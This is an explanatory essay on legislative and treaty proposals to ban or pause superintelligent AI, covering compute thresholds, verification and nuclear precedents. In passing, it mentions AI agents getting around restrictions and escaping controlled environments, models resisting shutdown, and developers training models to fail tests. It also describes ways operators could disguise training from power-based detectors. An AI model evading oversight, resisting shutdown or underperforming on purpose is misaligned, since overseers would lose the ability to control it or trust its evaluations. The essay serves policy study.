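Alongside the permanent ban there would be an immediate pause on work on advanced AI. According to Stan, the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines advanced systems as those trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. For a language model, training compute is roughly six operations for every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) multiplied by every token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, published in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

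6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

A model that anyone could download two years before the bill was already at nearly four times the bill's threshold. The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold, but developers who exceed it take on extra duties rather than having to stop.

The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. These conditions concern the government's readiness, and an administration could meet them early with weak rules or never meet them. For example, Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but opponents in the Senate delayed the confirmation of its first director until July 2013. People who wanted to prolong the AI pause would have a reason to use the same tactic.

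After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and each model would need approval before release. The department would monitor systems from development onwards and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting a shutdown command. *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, in Tom's Guide, reports that the department could order a company to disconnect a system from the internet, modify it or disable it.

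The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban. This is its least convincing power, because a system that met the second test could by definition overpower humanity. Officials could rely on destroying it only if they found it before it acted, or if it was able to resist but not inclined to.

Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what Sanders and Casar call a "corporate death penalty", losing their authorisation to operate and the assets and intellectual property involved.

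According to Tom's Guide, the prison sentences would apply to certain company decision-makers, and to individuals acting outside a company, who recklessly violated the law. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious and unjustified risk. This standard matters because nobody can tell exactly what a model will be able to do before training it, so a developer may discover a forbidden ability only in the finished model. If prosecutors had to prove intent, they could hardly ever convict anyone. Under a recklessness standard, they could use a company's internal warnings as evidence, although that would also give its managers a reason not to ask for warnings in writing.

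The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* presents the pause as a way to hold companies to their promises. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promised in 2023 to stop enlarging its models or delay their release if they outpaced its safeguards, and OpenAI and Meta later made similar statements. The sponsors also cite the July 2026 tests in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got around their restrictions.

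An American law cannot stop a laboratory in another country, so the bill would commit the United States to seeking international agreements, working with allies and using measures such as export controls to keep anyone from building superintelligence anywhere. This would make indefinite prevention a national goal, but the bill leaves the terms of any treaty to negotiators.

### Sobel's bill in the British Parliament

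On 8 September 2026, Labour MP Alex Sobel presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which is meant to prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and beyond. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns about the risk of human extinction from AI, drafted the bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

Sobel's bill defines superintelligence by the damage a system could do. This avoids an argument about how many human skills a machine has to surpass, and it ties the ban to the harm it is meant to prevent. But damage is harder to test than skill, because examiners cannot let a model try to bring down a country's power grid. They have to infer what it could do from smaller tests in closed environments, and a developer with billions of pounds at stake would dispute the inference.

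The bill deals with this partly by restricting "precursors" as well. ControlAI had explained the idea in *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan to prevent superintelligence for twenty years. The plan would forbid AI systems that improve other AI systems or that can break out of the environment their developers confine them to. Both abilities would probably appear before superintelligence, so banning them leaves regulators some time to act.

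Restricting the precursors to superintelligence would also restrict abilities that are useful for other things. Engineers routinely use language models to write and check software, including the software that trains the next model. A strict ban on AI that improves AI would outlaw much of this. Casar describes the target of the American bill more narrowly, as "recursive self-improvement", in which models build better versions of themselves without human input. But a company could get around that wording by having one engineer approve each step and claiming that a human was still involved. A regulator would have to decide how much of the work a machine may do, and that share can grow a little every month without any obvious point at which to object.

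Even a strong British law would directly control only a small part of the industry. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but most of the computers that train the largest models are in the United States and China. Figueiredo (*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026) describes the bill as a first step towards international rules. The bill could serve that purpose even if it stopped no projects, by giving British diplomats a definition and a domestic ban to offer in negotiations.

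### Drafts that limit computation

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, have worked out in the most detail what a treaty might contain. In November 2025 Aaron Scher and three colleagues published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They define superintelligence as AI so far beyond the human level in cognitive performance that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This definition is close to the second test in the American bill.

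The restrictions in the MIRI draft do not depend on that definition, however. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, and would forbid using more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further. Developers would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations in advance. An inspector could therefore find a violation by measuring electricity use and counting chips, without judging how intelligent the resulting model was.

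Members would also have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which companies have used widely for training since 2022. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might achieve 40% of that in practice, so 16 of them would manage about 6 × 10¹⁵. At that rate, an unregistered cluster would need five years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations. A group that secretly linked a hundred such clusters could reach it in less than three weeks, which is why the drafters want to track the chips themselves.

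A cap on training compute becomes weaker as researchers learn to get more from each operation. The MIRI draft therefore also forbids research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. This goes well beyond forbidding a device and is closer to Bill Joy's proposal that people give up some dangerous knowledge. In this field, many thousands of people already have most of that knowledge and can publish new ideas without a laboratory. Members could use force as a last resort against a country that continued regardless.

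Existing applications that the coalition considered safe could continue. The drafters propose a moratorium that would last until AI development could proceed without the dangers they describe, which is a very demanding condition. They concede that governments do not yet have the will to sign such an agreement.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) a ban on training a model with more than 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times MIRI's limit, or running one at more than 10²⁰ operations a second. The second cap, equal to the full capacity of about 100,000 H100 chips, restricts how fast a model can run and how many copies can work together. A developer training a model at that speed would reach the first cap in about four months.

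Aguirre is mainly concerned about systems that combine intelligence, generality and autonomy. He argues that people can get most of what they want from AI with tools that have only one or two of these qualities, such as a program that predicts how proteins fold. A compute cap is a crude way to prevent this combination because it applies regardless of what a model is for. A very large weather model with no autonomy could exceed the cap, while a small autonomous agent could stay below it. It is also unclear how long any cap could hold as training becomes cheaper.

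The Future of Life Institute also organised the *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, which calls for a prohibition but does not draft one. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, and political opponents such as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, President Barack Obama's national security adviser. The prohibition would last until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence's development "will be done safely and controllably", and strong public support for it.

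Both conditions must be met, and a small group of dissenting scientists might be enough to block the first, scientific consensus on safety. Alta Charo's objection to the undefined "societal consensus" on gene editing applies here too. Opinion polls could measure public support if someone set the question and the threshold. Scientific consensus is harder to establish because specialists disagree about what would demonstrate safety. Still, the signatories have named the kind of evidence that would change the policy, whereas the permanent ban in the American bill could end only through repeal.

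### Would a current model already be illegal?

Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition between announcing the bill and introducing it. Their one-page summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system able to "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level.

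The leading models of 2026 would probably have met that early definition. They can translate between dozens of languages, write working software, solve hard mathematical problems and answer medical exam questions at least as well as most people. A prosecutor would only have had to show that these tasks made up a broad range. Taken literally, the ban proposed in the summary would have covered products that hundreds of millions of people were using.

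In the version the sponsors introduced, a system must exceed human performance, not just match it, in most domains. Whether the ban covers a current model therefore depends on which humans it has to beat, and neither the early summary nor the sponsors' later press release specifies this. Suppose a court listed 20 cognitive domains, and a model outperformed the average adult in 13 of them, a typical professional in 7 and the best specialist alive in 2. The model would be illegal if the law meant the average adult, and legal if it meant professionals or specialists.

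The list of domains matters just as much. If mathematics were split into algebra, geometry, statistics and so on, a model that is good at mathematics would succeed in several domains instead of one. It would fail in several if the list also included raising a child, settling a family quarrel and running a small business for a year. Two honest experts could disagree even about a single domain, because a model may do well in an examination and badly in the job the examination is meant to prepare people for.

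The bill's structure suggests that its sponsors do not think current models are superintelligent. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI, after which companies could apply for charters. The pause and the charters would have little purpose if the ban already covered every advanced model. American courts usually prefer a reading that gives each part of a law some effect. They also tend to resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour, and may strike the law down if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids. So a current model would probably be legal under the bill as introduced, but the pause would apply when its developer tried to train a successor.

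This protection might not last, because models improve in small steps. A company could add a little skill in several domains with each update until its product exceeded human performance in most of them, without any one update looking like the creation of superintelligence. If the department set a list of domains and a passing mark in advance, developers would at least know where the limit was, but they would also have a reason to train models to fail a few of the tests.

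The second definition, which concerns destroying or disempowering humanity, raises a different problem because the ability comes in degrees. If experts believed that a model would succeed once in a thousand attempts, it is unclear whether it would have "sufficient capabilities". A thousand independent attempts at those odds would have a 63% chance of at least one success. A thousand agents working together might also be dangerous even if a single agent were harmless, so a law about what "a system" can do has to settle whether they count as one system or a thousand.

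Sanders and Casar also changed this part. Their early summary included systems that could disempower humanity by "overthrowing or undermining" the US government, but the later press release mentions only overthrowing it. Many things can undermine a government, including a successful campaign of false rumours, so the older wording would have given an administration a pretext to ban software that embarrassed it.

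Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced an earlier American bill, S. 2938, in September 2025. According to CongressDocket, its definition of superintelligence includes both long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance. The bill would create a federal testing programme rather than ban such systems outright. According to the text reproduced by Congress.wiki, the programme would help Congress judge whether AI could reach superintelligence or escape human oversight. A vague definition does less harm in a testing bill than in a ban, because a mistake leads to an unnecessary test rather than a prison sentence.

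The 2025 statement has the highest threshold. It concerns AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, which no existing model can do. A law with that definition would not affect current products, but it might take effect too late, since a system could become impossible to control while still worse than the best humans at some tasks.

Limits on training compute avoid these disputes, and their effects are easy to calculate for models of known size. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

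| Proposal | Limit in operations | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Grok 4 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft agreement | 10²⁴ | over | over | over |
| Sanders and Casar, pause | 10²⁵ | under | over | over |
| S. 2938, testing only | 10²⁶ | under | under | over |
| Aguirre, ban on training | 10²⁷ | under | under | under |

DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as Llama 3.1 on many tests, although its main training run used less than a tenth of the computation. The pause would therefore have covered one model and missed another that was about as capable. A lower limit covers more of the dangerous models but also more of the harmless ones, and MIRI's drafters accept this because they think missing one dangerous model could be fatal. Someone who thinks superintelligence is further away or less dangerous has more reason to prefer Aguirre's figure.

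Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that American government documents would use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. If officials do so, the term will mean any AI in government documents but a forbidden kind of AI in the bill, so any law on the subject will need to define it.

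### Slowing down without a ban

Some people building advanced AI also want to slow its development, but they do not want to ban superintelligence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps. Independent evaluators would work inside AI companies, the companies would coordinate their pace, and governments would cooperate internationally. He committed Anthropic to the first step. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match the commitment on evaluators.

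Pacing has practical advantages over a ban. It does not require anyone to define superintelligence, because evaluators can examine what each new model does. Companies can begin without a law and adjust the speed as evidence arrives. Pacing also keeps the people who know these systems best cooperating with regulators, whereas a ban would give some of them a reason to move abroad.

A voluntary promise is weak because the company can withdraw it. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reason is understandable, since a company that stops alone may lose its customers to a less careful one, but it applies to every company in the race. Coordination would remove the problem if all of them joined. In the United States, however, agreements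 between competitors to hold back products can violate antitrust law, so even a voluntary slowdown might need help from Congress.

Supporters of pacing and supporters of a ban also disagree about what should happen when nobody is sure whether a system is safe. A ban keeps superintelligence illegal until someone persuades lawmakers to allow it, while pacing lets development continue unless evaluators find a reason to stop. If each new generation of models has a 20% chance of being catastrophically dangerous, and evaluators miss one dangerous generation in ten, each release carries a 2% risk and ten releases carry a combined risk of about 18%. If slower progress gave evaluators time to improve, so that they missed only one in a hundred, the combined risk would be about 2%.

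An advocate of pacing would say that the second figure shows the benefit of taking more time. An advocate of a ban would reply that 2% is still far too much, and that nobody has shown evaluators to be anywhere near that reliable. The numbers are invented to illustrate a real disagreement. Pacing is the better policy if evaluation improves faster than the models become dangerous and if evaluators have the authority to stop a release, because describing a danger more accurately does not prevent it.

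Employees of the leading companies are divided. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that several endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said "we shouldn't be playing such games" with a technology that could turn out very well or very badly. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current course. Like the biologists who gave up their work on mirror cells, these employees are arguing against their financial interest, which makes their warnings more credible. But nearly all the leading specialists in the biologists' small field agreed with them, while a handful of signatures from companies with thousands of employees is not evidence of a consensus.

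Other critics object to any pause. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, said in a statement (ITIF, 2026) that banning advances in AI would be "a profound mistake", because more capable systems could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. This criticism is too broad to apply to the permanent ban, since companies with charters could keep improving AI that fell short of superintelligence. It is a fair criticism of the pause, which would stop work on every new model above the compute threshold, whatever its purpose, until the new department was ready.

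### The politics in Washington and London

The American bill remains in committee. Republicans controlled both houses of Congress when Sanders and Casar introduced it, and Trump opposes its central aim. The day before they introduced it, he told the UN General Assembly, "We will only encourage superintelligence." His administration has preferred voluntary measures. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes a June 2026 executive order that created a process for developers to share their most advanced models with the government before release, if they wish. Trump also announced plans for an "AI Force" and an official to lead federal AI policy.

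Narrower measures have more support in Congress. In September, 10 House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up bills on AI oversight after agents had escaped from controlled environments. Opposition to the AI industry also crosses party lines. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) points out that Sanders and Bannon have both campaigned against data centres. But people may dislike a data centre because of its noise or its effect on electricity prices without supporting a permanent ban on a technology that does not yet exist.

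Sanders and Casar say their bill should be a top priority if Democrats win both houses in the elections of November 2026. Even then it would have to be reintroduced, because unpassed bills lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, the tactic of blocking a vote by refusing to end debate. Trump could veto the bill until his term ends in January 2029, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each house. A ban is therefore very unlikely before 2029 unless he changes his mind or an accident changes the minds of many Republicans. The sponsors could get parts of the bill passed sooner, such as mandatory tests or limits on AI that designs biological weapons, by attaching them to bills that Congress has to pass.

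The British government has refused to support Sobel's bill. Figueiredo reports that ministers are "exploring" more limited action on risks to national security. Lord Leong, answering for the government in the House of Lords on 3 February 2026, said that some experts expected AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030, with significant effects on the economy and national security (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He said the government assesses serious risks through its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models.

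Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, introduced by a legislator without the government's backing. Such bills seldom become law, because the government controls most of the timetable and leaves them only a few Fridays a year. The bill's second reading, when members debate its general principles, was scheduled for Friday 13 November 2026. A bill low on the day's list may get no debate, and once time has run out a single member can block it by calling "object". Campaigners often use these bills to build support for a later government bill, and ControlAI can use this one to find out which members would vote for a ban.

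## Whether a ban on superintelligence could last, compared with the limits on nuclear weapons

Governments would have to keep a ban on superintelligence effective for decades. Supporters often cite nuclear weapons as evidence that rival states can limit a powerful technology for that long. Physicists failed to keep the science behind the bomb secret in 1939, but only nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than people feared in the 1960s.

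### The attempt to keep fission secret

In January 1939, physicists in New York heard that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus. If each split released enough new neutrons to split further nuclei, the resulting chain reaction could drive a power station or a bomb. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard tried to keep the next discoveries from Nazi Germany. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" when Szilard suggested secrecy to him.

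By the middle of March, the Columbia physicists and Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris had each found that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Joliot's group published at once. Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay the Columbia papers while Szilard and his friends recruited other laboratories. Under their plan, authors would still send papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery, but the journals would not print them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange copies privately. Leading British physicists promised support, and Niels Bohr went along although he doubted the plan would work.

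In early April Joliot's group refused and cabled that it would publish, so the Columbia physicists gave up and released their own papers. On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate that each uranium nucleus that split released between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany then warned their governments, and both countries began official research on uranium.

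Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account, attributes Joliot's refusal to join the agreement to one letter that an American journal had published before everyone had joined. Weart, drawing on private papers and interviews, found more reasons. Joliot believed in open science, and he doubted that everybody would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees. If others published first, his group might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. The group also thought a bomb was many years away. An AI laboratory could give similar reasons today for refusing to stop first.

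A second attempt to keep fission research secret was more successful. In June 1940, as German troops overran France, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Fermi had already withheld his finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German physicists measured the absorption wrongly, gave up on carbon, and never obtained enough of the rare form of hydrogen they tried instead. This secrecy held back a rival, but the United States used the same results to build the bomb.

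### From four nuclear states to nine

At a news conference on 21 March 1963, President John F. Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that the world might have ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (transcript, American Presidency Project). *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, counts nine nuclear powers, with about 12,187 warheads between them. Six countries have built a first bomb since Kennedy spoke, about one a decade, and one of them, South Africa, later dismantled its weapons.

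Kennedy was arguing for a nuclear test ban, and he expected the spread only if diplomacy failed. The main result of that diplomacy was the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, and the five recognised nuclear states promise to work towards disarmament. The treaty only partly explains the low number. The United States protected allies such as Japan and West Germany, which might otherwise have wanted a bomb, and many other governments never wanted one enough to pay for it.

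The NPT also had an easier task than a ban on superintelligence would have. It slows the spread of a weapon that already exists, and the world has so far survived having nine nuclear states. People who want to ban superintelligence fear that the first one could be fatal, so by their standard the ban would fail if even one were built.

### How inspectors find a bomb programme

Inspection works because a bomb needs material that is very hard to make. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains an explosive chain reaction, and weapons designers usually want about 90%. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as roughly enough for a first bomb. A country would have to process about six tonnes of natural uranium to get that much uranium-235, and this would take about 6,000 of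 Iran's earliest centrifuges a year. To make plutonium, it would need a reactor and a plant to separate the plutonium from spent fuel.

IAEA inspectors compare a plant's records with their own measurements, seal containers, install cameras and swab surfaces for stray particles. For a long time they mainly visited sites that governments had declared. Iraq, an NPT member, hid a large weapons programme that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then gained wider powers to look for undeclared sites, but only in countries that accept them.

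Inspectors found that North Korea was cheating, but nobody stopped it. The country joined the NPT in 1985, and in 1992 inspectors' samples did not match its account of how much plutonium it had made. It announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. SIPRI estimates that it now has around 60 warheads and enough material for at least 30 more.

Iran is the most urgent case in 2026. Outlook India's *Iran Reaffirms NPT Commitment As Hardliners Push For Nuclear Bomb* reports that after American and Israeli attacks on Iran's nuclear sites, IAEA inspectors can reach only the Bushehr power station, and the agency cannot verify what has happened to Iran's nuclear material. Iran says it remains in the NPT. One of its lawmakers has argued that if the country changes its policy, it should build a bomb first and withdraw afterwards. UA.News' *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT*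 explains that a member can leave legally with three months' notice.

Some states have disarmed. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and joined the NPT in 1991, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory by 1996, and Libya abandoned a secret programme in 2003. But in 2011 rebels overthrew Libya's ruler with help from NATO bombing, and Russia later invaded Ukraine. Other governments may conclude that disarming is dangerous, whether or not the weapons would have protected either country.

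### Chips, data centres and copies

Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most powerful ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Large training runs are also hard to hide. To carry out 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, a developer would need about 290,000 H100 chips working at 40% of their capacity. With servers and cooling, they would draw roughly 400 megawatts, as much as several hundred thousand homes. Satellites can detect a site that large, and the local electricity company has to know about it.

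| | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce ingredient | Highly enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips |
| Visible sites | Enrichment plants and reactors | Large data centres |
| What another copy takes | Kilograms of new material | A copy of a file, and chips to run it |
| How the amount needed changes | Very little, because physics sets it | It falls as training methods improve |
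| Civilian use of the same equipment | Electricity, medicine and research | Most of the AI industry |

The limits on nuclear weapons become a poor guide once somebody has trained a superintelligent model, because the model is a file that can be copied. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. A spy who steals that file has the finished model, whereas one who steals a bomb design still needs plutonium. Running the model takes chips, though far fewer than training it did. A ban therefore has to prevent the first dangerous training run, because inspectors could not reliably recover every copy afterwards.

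Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is fairly optimistic. He concludes that the foreseeable problems of AI verification could be reduced to a level that nuclear inspectors have managed, if governments prepare. Governments would need affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and a partial inspection system that they could extend quickly once they had the political will. But Baker is writing about AI development that uses thousands of specialised chips, and the number a dangerous model needs may fall.

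### Checking what the chips are doing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into several tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that declared work is what its operator claims and that it follows the rules. They also have to check that no undeclared work is done in known data centres, and that nobody has hidden data centres. The paper proposes six largely independent sources of evidence: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies.

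Governments could start using the human sources soon, but nobody knows how reliable they would be. For example, insiders exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme about fifteen years late. Most of the technical methods still need development, and Baker and colleagues expect cheats could get around them until researchers make substantial progress.

Researchers have made some of that progress with power measurements. During training, thousands of chips work in step, using more power while they calculate and less while they exchange results, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. Chips answering users' requests have no such regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a way to follow the rhythm as it drifts. In the paper's simulations, a meter taking two readings a second was enough to detect at least 96% of undisguised training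 in five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

An operator can disguise the rhythm of training's power use by varying the amount of work in each cycle. The most extreme version hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but the detection method still caught at least 87% of such runs over a day. In small experiments, this disguise also raised the computation needed for the same result by 93–267%. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, those gains would offset the increase in about 7 to 14 months. Kimpson and colleagues used simulated power data throughout, and their method can also flag other work with a similar rhythm as training.

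Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a related idea on an Nvidia H200 chip. He recorded the chip's current for 23.4 hours and fitted a detector only to the permitted work, so that it would flag anything different. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of five-second samples of forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary requests, typically within three seconds.

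Kimpson's detector raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But if every chip in a data centre of 100,000 raised false alarms independently at that rate, inspectors would face about 270,000 a day, so they would have to combine readings from many chips. A more serious weakness is that an operator could cheat while the detector's threshold is being set. When Kimpson added 18 samples of training to the 340 used to set it, the detector missed one kind of hidden training completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong. He did not test the detector against an operator who keeps adjusting the disguise to fool it.

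Other methods are less advanced. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches a design for a device that would record the data entering and leaving a cluster, but does not deal with hidden data centres. Some researchers want chips that start a training run only when every party to an agreement has approved it cryptographically. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), nobody has built a prototype.

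Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. Inspectors who can walk through a data centre and examine its machines depend less on remote sensors. Such inspections would help at known sites if governments allowed them. Russia never let inspectors into its main military biology laboratories. To find hidden sites, governments would have to track chips from the factory and rely on spies, satellites and informers.

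### How long a cap on training compute would hold

Inspectors can count operations, but the number of operations that a dangerous model needs is not fixed. Suppose that it needs D operations today, that a treaty sets a cap of C, and that training methods become g times as efficient each year. After t years the model needs D/gᵗ operations, so it fits under the cap when

t = log(D/C) / log(g)

If D is 10²⁷ and the cap is 10²⁵, methods have to become 100 times as efficient. If efficiency triples every year, that takes about 4.2 years. The last column of the table uses the stricter cap in the MIRI draft.

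| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until the model fits under 10²⁵ | Time until it fits under 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 11.4 years | 17.0 years |
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

A cap ten times lower therefore lasts only about two years longer at the middle rate. By the time the model can be trained with under 10²⁵ operations, the training run is also much easier to hide. A developer could complete it in 100 days with about 2,900 H100 chips, which would draw about 4 megawatts and could fit in an ordinary industrial building. At $2 an hour per chip, the run would cost about $14 million.

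Estimates of the yearly gain vary widely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that, among models from 2012 to 2023, the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a gain of 2.8 times a year, the cap of 10²⁵ would last 4.4 years. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time was five to 14 months, so the cap could last from 2.8 to 7.8 years. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), researchers at Epoch AI estimated a faster rate from models' test scores.

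Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that much of the past gain in AI training efficiency came from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. They could account, from small-scale experiments and the wider literature, for less than a hundredfold gain between 2012 and 2023, or about 1.5 times a year. If they are right, developers confined to small runs would benefit less from new methods, and a cap on run size would last longer than the usual estimates imply.

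Other developments would make the cap fail sooner. Developers can improve a finished model by giving it tools or letting it work longer on each problem, and a cap on training restricts neither. AI that helps with research may also speed up the search for better methods. The estimate also assumes that a dangerous model now needs 10²⁷ operations. If it needs only 10²⁶, the cap of 10²⁵ would last half as long.

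Efficiency cannot improve for ever, but the minimum computation needed may be well below the cap. Joseph Carlsmith estimated in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy that 10¹⁵ operations a second are probably enough to match the human brain, though the true figure could be 100 times higher or lower. At that rate, a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in its first thirty years. The comparison is loose because evolution had prepared the brain to learn, but it gives no reason to think that human-level learning needs more than 10²⁵ operations.

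### Restricting research as well

The MIRI draft's limits on research are meant to slow the efficiency gains that weaken a cap. If they cut the yearly gain from threefold to 1.5-fold, the cap of 10²⁵ would last 11.4 years instead of 4.2. Governments could also lower the cap every year, but they would outlaw more and more ordinary software.

Enforcing limits on research would be much harder than counting chips. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared in a 2017 paper by researchers at Google. They trained their largest version in three and a half days on eight chips, using about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. That is less than 1/400 of the level at which the MIRI draft would require developers to report a run, and inspectors watching data centres would not have noticed it.

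The people enforcing a ban would have to watch researchers instead, which means reading unpublished papers, questioning employees and deciding which ideas are too useful to publish. Breit could censor fission research because a few journals printed nearly all the important papers and most of their authors feared Germany. AI researchers can put a paper online the day they finish it, and many work for companies that publish little. In the United States, the First Amendment would make it difficult to punish researchers for publishing. A ban could also stop useful safety work, because research that improves our understanding of how models learn can also show how to train them more cheaply.

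Some of the losses to researchers would be easier to reduce. Szilard suggested paying young physicists who gave up publications, and Breit promised authors that their papers would eventually appear with the original dates. Similar compensation might persuade AI researchers to cooperate, but it would not restrain a government that wanted the results for itself.

### Should a country stop if its rivals may not?

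Many opponents of a ban accept that superintelligence is dangerous but argue that if the United States stops and China does not, the world will face the same danger with less careful people in charge.

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, tests this argument with simple games. Two players each choose whether to build. A player who builds loses one unit, and a player who builds alone also takes the other's ten units. In this ordinary arms race, each player does better by building, whatever the other does. Grace then adds some chance that everyone loses everything if anyone builds. If destruction is certain, neither player has a reason to build, even if the other does.

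At a 50% chance of destruction, she finds that each player should do whatever the other does. Her payoffs also give the result for any other chance, p. If the rival holds back, building is worth 9 − 20p and holding back is worth nothing. If the rival builds, building is worth −1 − 10p and holding back is worth −10. So a player should always build when p is below 45% and never build when it is above 90%. In between, a player who is unsure about the rival should hold back if the chance that the rival will do the same is greater than

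0.9/p − 1

Grace stresses that these numbers are made up. In them, extinction is no worse than losing to a rival. The last column below shows the results if extinction is ten times as bad.

| Chance that building destroys everyone | Confidence in the rival needed to stop | The same, if extinction is ten times as bad as losing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Stopping is never better | 80% |
| 20% | Stopping is never better | 35% |
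| 50% | 80% | 8% |
| 75% | 20% | 2% |

Someone who sees a 10% risk and considers extinction far worse than defeat should therefore want to stop, but only with good evidence that the rival will stop too. Verification can supply that evidence. Without it, two governments that would both prefer to stop could keep building because each suspects the other will.

The games assume that a second builder adds no danger. If racing makes both sides careless, stopping alone looks better. In a more detailed model, Grace lets players divide their effort between safety and speed, and each benefits from half of the other's safety work. In one example, unsafe AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and the rival puts no effort into safety. The player's best choice is still to put everything into safety and let the rival win, because a rival with half-adequate safety is less dangerous than a player who wins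 carelessly. With other plausible numbers, racing is the better choice, and Grace claims only that the answer is not obvious.

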